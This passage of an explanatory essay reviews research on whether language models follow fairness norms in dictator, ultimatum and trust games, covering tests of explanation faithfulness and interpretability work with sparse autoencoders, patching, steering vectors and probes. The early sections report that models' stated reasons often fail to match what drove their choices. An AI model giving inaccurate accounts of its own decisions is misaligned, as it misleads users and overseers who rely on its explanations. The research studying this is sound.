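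*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out a general test of whether a model's explanations match its decisions. Researchers change one detail of a prompt, check whether the decision changes, and then check whether the new explanation mentions that detail. In the ultimatum game, they could replace a human responder with an AI. If the model then cuts its offer from 50% to 10% and explains the new offer only in terms of fairness, its explanation omits the change that caused the lower offer.

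In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) estimated how often models correctly name the reason for their choices. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extra reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software that differed on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, each rated low, medium or high. After each choice, the model named the attribute that had mattered most.

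Freedman and Toni used thousands of choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. If *d* is the difference between the two options on an attribute and *β* is the weight, that attribute contributes *βd* to the choice. They treated the attribute with the largest contribution toward the predicted option as the driver of the choice.

On new problems, these weights predicted the model's choice 80.4% of the time. The attribute the model named matched the one estimated to drive its choice only 61.0% of the time. So the choices followed a pattern, but the models didn't describe it very accurately.

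The 61% match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing would match. When a model chooses the option that the weights didn't predict, the attribute it names will usually favor that option and so can't match. Leaving those cases out raises the match rate to at most 76%. But often only one or two attributes favor an option, so picking at random among them would match roughly 60% of the time. The models therefore did better than guessing, but probably not by much.

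The estimated driver may not be the true cause, since it comes from a simple model fitted to the choices. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in that model. But the attributes the chatbots named weren't arbitrary. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the chatbots almost never named it.

Extra reasoning improved the match for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3 in all three subjects but worsened it for Ministral, though Ministral's two versions also had different training. Researchers still have no settled way to check whether an explanation accurately reflects the process behind an answer, and their conclusions vary with the task and model, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

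*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking for an explanation may also change the choice. A model that must justify its split might choose whichever is easiest to justify, which will often be an equal split. Comparing offers with and without a required rationale would show the size of this effect.

### What a mismatch shows

People also explain their choices after making them, and their stated and revealed preferences often differ. A mismatch isn't enough to show that a chatbot has no fairness norm, because the same test would show that many people have none. On Bicchieri's account, a person can have a norm without being able to describe it. A chatbot could likewise divide money by a stable rule and explain the result badly.

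A match between a chatbot's stated reasons and its choices does not prove that it follows a fairness norm, because a model that writes its rationale after its decision can always produce one that fits. If the reasons reliably failed to match the choices, they would not be evidence for or against a norm, and researchers would have to rely on the choices.

Someone who defends an equal split as fair may feel bound by that reason the next time, and other people may hold them to it, but a chatbot in a new conversation has no record of what it wrote before. Gu and colleagues warn that within a single conversation a model often adjusts its answers to fit earlier ones, so they asked each question separately. But a stated principle doesn't reliably guide later choices, even when it is in the model's instructions. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own ranking of values there, its choices usually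 didn't follow the ranking more closely, and the Claude models followed it less.

For the question of norms, whether a rationale predicts the same model's choices in other situations matters more than whether it describes the cause of one offer. A model that explains an offer of half by the risk of refusal should give much less in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, while a model that explains it by fairness should still give about half. Researchers could collect rationales from many models in the ultimatum game, then have each model play the dictator game in separate conversations without asking for reasons. If the models that wrote about fairness gave no more than those that wrote about refusal, their talk of fairness would not help predict how they divide money.

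## Changing choices from inside the model

A chatbot's stated reasons don't reliably explain its offer, and rewording a game changes several things at once. Some researchers avoid both problems by changing the model's internal activity and keeping the prompt the same. If one internal change alters a model's choices as dictator, proposer and responder, those choices probably have a common cause, as they would if the model followed a fairness norm. The method requires access to that internal activity, so the studies use open-weight models, which are smaller and older than the leading chatbots.

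### Features, patching and steering

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and revises them in a series of layers before picking the next word. A single number in a list rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses the same numbers to represent many ideas. A feature is a pattern across the whole list that is easier to interpret. For example, one feature might appear when the text is about halves.

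To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate neural network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a few patterns at a time:

activity ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + a constant

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active. "Sparse" means nearly all the strengths are zero at any moment. Researchers have to work out what each feature means from the text that activates it, or from the words it makes more likely, because the autoencoder doesn't name the features.

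A feature that is active when a model gives money away may not affect the gift. Suppose a feature has a strength of 5 when the model is prompted to be generous and 2 when it is prompted to be selfish. In activation patching, researchers run the selfish prompt again with the feature set to 5. If the model now gives more, the feature can affect the gift.

Steering uses the same difference but works with any prompt. Researchers multiply the feature's direction by the difference in strength (3 here) and add the result to the model's activity, or subtract it to push the other way. Ma (2025), in *Steering Prosocial AI Agents*, had already used internal directions to change a model's choices in the dictator game.

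### The difference one word makes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, tested whether a direction found in the dictator game also affects other games. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, divide $100. The model gave away 46% on average with a neutral prompt, 49% when the prompt called it a "generous decision maker", and 22% when "selfish" replaced "generous". These averages come from the probabilities the model assigned to its ten most likely answers in one run, not from repeated play.

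The word "generous" raised giving by only 3 percentage points, while "selfish" lowered it by 24. The two prompts therefore mostly contrast giving about half with giving much less, and they provide very little information about what would make the model give away more than half.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for features that differed between the two prompts. They kept a feature only if the difference had the same sign in eight other prompt pairs, which changed the sum or used words like "prosocial" and "egoistic". From more than eight million features, they selected the 2,048 most strongly linked to the contrast.

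They sorted these features by the kind of task in which each was most active. One set of tasks required quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive, and the other required reasoning in several steps, such as math word problems. This tied 327 features to quick judgment and 328 to deliberate reasoning, and left 1,393 unclassified.

Under the generous prompt, patching the deliberate-reasoning features to their selfish values lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Patching the quick-judgment features lowered it by 1.0 point, and patching an equal number of random unclassified features lowered it by 0.6. Patching in generous values under the selfish prompt raised giving by similar amounts. So a few hundred features account for more than a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts.

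Zhang and colleagues suggest that fairness may be more closely tied to deliberate processing than to automatic responses. But the model had to answer with a single number and wrote out no reasoning. Features that are active in math problems may simply help a model choose a number, which would explain why changing them changes the gift.

The features' labels have the same ambiguity. The researchers classified a feature as "fairness" if it promoted words like "half", "middle" or "50", and as "self-interested" if it promoted words like "zero", "low" or "small". A feature that promotes the word "zero" will lower gifts whether or not it represents selfishness.

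### The same push in the ultimatum game

Zhang and colleagues then combined the 655 classified features into one steering vector and removed the persona from the prompt. In the dictator game, adding the vector moved gifts toward an equal split, and subtracting it moved them toward zero.

The vector also changed the model's choices in games it didn't come from. In the trust game, an investor sends money to another player, who receives triple the amount and may send some back. The model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering. Contributions to a shared fund also rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering.

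In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised both the model's offers as proposer and its minimum acceptable offer as responder, while negative steering lowered both. The paper plots these changes but doesn't state the averages, so their direction is clearer than their size.

The responder's result is surprising for a vector made from the words "generous" and "selfish". A responder who cares more about the proposer has less reason to refuse, because refusing $20 out of $100 costs the proposer $80. More generosity should lower the minimum acceptable offer, or leave it unchanged if it is already as low as possible. A stronger dislike of getting less than the proposer should raise the minimum.

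Subtracting the vector makes the model play more like a payoff-maximizer in both roles, offering less and accepting smaller offers. Adding it raises both the model's offers and the minimum it will accept, as a rule of equal division would, so the vector doesn't act like pure generosity. This model's offers and its minimum seem to share a cause, even though many chatbots offer half and accept almost anything.

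### Equality or the number 50

The same results could occur without any concern for fairness if the vector pulled answers toward 50 when added and toward zero when subtracted, because this would raise and lower both offers and minimums.

The researchers also varied how much the recipient got for each dollar given, as Dodivers and Rafai did, which helps distinguish the possible explanations. When each dollar given from $100 becomes $4, a gift of $20 leaves both players with $80. A push toward equal payoffs should therefore move gifts toward $20, while a pull toward the midpoint should move them toward $50.

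| What positive steering increases | Ordinary dictator gift | Gift when each $1 becomes $4 | Ultimatum offer | Minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Up | Up | Up | Down, or unchanged |
| Guilt only | Toward $50 | Toward $20 | Toward $50 | Unchanged |
| Guilt and envy | Toward $50 | Toward $20 | Toward $50 | Up |
| Pull toward the midpoint | Toward $50 | Toward $50 | Toward $50 | Toward $50 |
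| Result in Zhang and colleagues | Up | Up | Up | Up |

Positive steering increased gifts even when each dollar given became $4 for the recipient. If the model was already giving more than $20 before steering, the larger gifts made the payoffs *less* equal, which is evidence against guilt and envy as Fehr and Schmidt define them. If it was giving less than $20, the result fits them. In both cases, the result also fits a pull toward the midpoint, or a rule of handing over half the money whatever it is worth to the recipient.

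As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied the vector to three trick questions that have numerical answers but involve no sharing. The answers barely changed. In one question, a patch of lily pads doubles every day and covers a lake in eight days, and the model must say when it covered half. The correct answer is seven days, though four is tempting. A vector that made the model halve whatever number it saw might have pushed the answer toward four, so this result counts against the crudest version of the objection.

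It doesn't count against a milder version, because these questions each have one right answer. It is hard to change a model's answer when the model is confident of it, whereas nothing in the dictator prompt determines how much to give. Dividing $100 between a safe and a risky investment would be a closer comparison, since any number from 0 to 100 is a reasonable answer and nobody else is affected. Zhang and colleagues ran that task and a similar one about saving, but to look for links between social preferences and attitudes to risk and time. Their results section presents the answers only as a plot.

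A simpler check would be to ask how much the model keeps. Every dictator prompt, including the ones used to find the features, asked how much the other player gets. With the new question, negative steering should raise the answer if the vector represents self-interest and lower it if the vector represents small numbers.

The vector might also represent playing a generous character, since it came from prompts that assigned one. Testing synonyms removed features tied to a single word, but "prosocial" describes much the same character as "generous". If so, adding the vector amounts to putting the persona in the prompt, and its effect in other games shows only that the character is consistent. The rise in the minimum acceptable offer counts against this interpretation, because a generous character should accept less. The interpretation could still be right if the model's idea of a generous person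 is someone who splits everything equally.

### Telling a responder to be altruistic

A second experiment, reported by Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared directly prompting a responder to be altruistic with steering the model internally. It used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, which played the responder 40 times at each offer, with 100 tokens to divide and offers starting at 10.

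Without a persona, the model began accepting offers above about 30 tokens. With an altruistic persona, it accepted even 10. A generous responder should behave this way, but positive steering had the opposite effect in the smaller model. This contrast makes it less likely that Zhang and colleagues' vector represents an altruistic character. The comparison isn't exact, because the two models differ in size, and one was asked for a minimum while the other was given actual offers.

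Fan and colleagues also searched a library of features from a sparse autoencoder and boosted one labeled "Altruistic and selfless behavior or intentions". They report that this changed the model's choices but don't state the resulting threshold. The feature wasn't among the ten most active when the model played normally. The three most active were about payoffs in social situations, game theory, and the language of negotiation.

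Boosting a feature can therefore change a choice even if the feature has little to do with how the model usually makes that choice. The activity of the game-theory features is weak evidence that the model was recalling published research. We would expect recall to activate them, but the prompt could also have done so, because it named the ultimatum game and described it as an experiment.

Their third method was a probe, a simple formula that predicts a choice from the model's internal activity. They trained it on the model's own decisions, labeling acceptances "high altruism" and refusals "low altruism", and then steered the model along the direction that best separated the two. This let them set the acceptance threshold at targets from 30 to 60 tokens.

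The labels are misleading, because a responder who cares only about money accepts everything too. In the training data, the model also mostly refused low offers and accepted high ones, so a probe could predict its choices well from the size of the offer alone. Steering along the probe's direction might make the model treat an offer of 20 as if it were 40, without changing its attitude to fairness.

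At the top of the range, the model would refuse an equal split more than half the time. A general tendency to say yes or no could explain this, but neither envy nor a rule of equal division can.

Another result suggests that the probe measured something other than altruism. Acceptances had higher probe scores than refusals, so the average score should have fallen as steering made the model refuse more offers, but it rose. When Fan and colleagues used the same method to change the model's risk-taking in a gambling task, the scores moved in the expected direction.

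Steering had no clear advantage over good prompts in the ultimatum game. When the prompt contained six worked examples with reasoning, the threshold fell from about 40 tokens to about 10 as the share of examples that accepted rose from none to all. Prompts gave much less gradual control in the gambling task, where "barely risky" had no effect and "slightly risky" made the model accept terrible bets, while steering changed its choices gradually. However, worked examples are the weakest method for learning about norms because they show the model which answer to copy.

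### From the currency trade to the plain game

A model may split a pot equally but give away nothing in a currency trade, and the masking experiments did not settle whether it uses unrelated rules in the two stories. Cook and colleagues have evidence that the stories share something inside the model. They built steering vectors, which they call control vectors, from pairs of currency-trade prompts that differed in a few words. For example, one prompt might describe the model as "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other as "a fair and equitable agent".

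For each pair of prompts, the researchers subtracted the model's internal activity under one prompt from its activity under the other. They then multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activity while the model played the plain dictator game.

The researchers tested Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, with about 100 answers at each strength of push. Pushing the models toward "rational" tended to move their offers toward zero, and pushing them toward "fair" tended to move their offers toward half. Even Gemma 3, which had offered nothing in the plain game, made more equal offers when the push was extreme.

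The paper labels two sets of results as the plain game, one with slight shifts and one with considerable shifts. The slight shifts probably come from the currency trade, because the paper attributes them to the currency story itself encouraging self-interest. If so, the vector had more effect in the plain game than in the story it came from. That makes sense if most models already offered almost nothing in the currency trade, because their offers could hardly go lower.

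The transfer is hard to explain if the models use entirely separate rules for the two stories. But the vector came from prompts that contained the word "fair", and a model that has learned to associate "fair" with "half" could apply that association to any story about dividing money. Researchers could build a more convincing vector without such words by comparing the model's activity when it chooses an equal split with its activity when it doesn't, at the same stakes and with the same prompt.

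The same vector could help explain why masking works. Researchers could measure how active the "fair" direction is in each story without steering the model. If it were strong in the plain game and weak in the currency trade, the model would seem to treat fairness as relevant only to the plain game. If it were equally strong in both, something else must be lowering the offers, such as a misunderstanding of the payoffs.

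### Whether there is a single scale

Zhang et al. and Cook et al. both treat self-interest as one end of a scale, with generosity or fairness at the other. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) casts some doubt on this. When a model was steered toward altruism, another model rated its answers as more altruistic. Steering it away from altruism made its choices slightly more selfish at first, but stronger steering increased its offers in both the dictator and ultimatum games.

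One explanation is that altruism and selfishness are separate directions, so removing one doesn't add the other. Another is that strong steering damages the model. At high strengths, its stated reasons stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Zhang and colleagues' vector kept lowering gifts up to its strongest negative setting, but they built it from both selfish and generous prompts, and the two papers' strength settings aren't comparable.

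### What a shared cause says about a norm

A fairness norm should affect choices in more than one game. A vector from the dictator game also changed investments in a trust game, and one from a currency trade changed gifts in the dictator game. There would be no obvious reason to expect this if the models had only memorized a separate answer for each famous experiment, so the transfer is reasonable evidence that recall isn't the whole explanation.

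If changing an internal representation shifts a model's answers across games, that is much weaker evidence against a learned stated preference. The model could have a single representation of what people call fair and use it whenever a prompt asks for a division. Changing that representation would then shift its answers in every game, just as changing a norm would.

Steering also shows what can change a choice, which may differ from what normally produces it. Patching is closer to the normal process because it uses feature strengths that the model itself produced. But it explains only the gap between a generous and a selfish persona, and doesn't explain why the model gives 46% without one. Researchers could test this by switching off the same features under the neutral prompt. If gifts stayed near half, the default would have to come from something else.

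A common cause is not enough to meet Bicchieri's definition, because following a norm also depends on beliefs about other people. Researchers could tell a model that most players in a group keep everything and that nobody in the group objects, then check whether the fairness direction becomes less active and offers fall with it.

They could also steer a model toward self-interest and ask it, in separate conversations, how it would divide $100 and which division most people consider fair. If it kept everything but still answered that most people consider an equal split fair, the features would be affecting its choices without affecting its knowledge of fairness, as one would expect if its choices depend on more than that knowledge. If the other person's share moved toward zero in both answers, the features would more likely be part of how the model represents fair division, or just part of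 how it picks a number.
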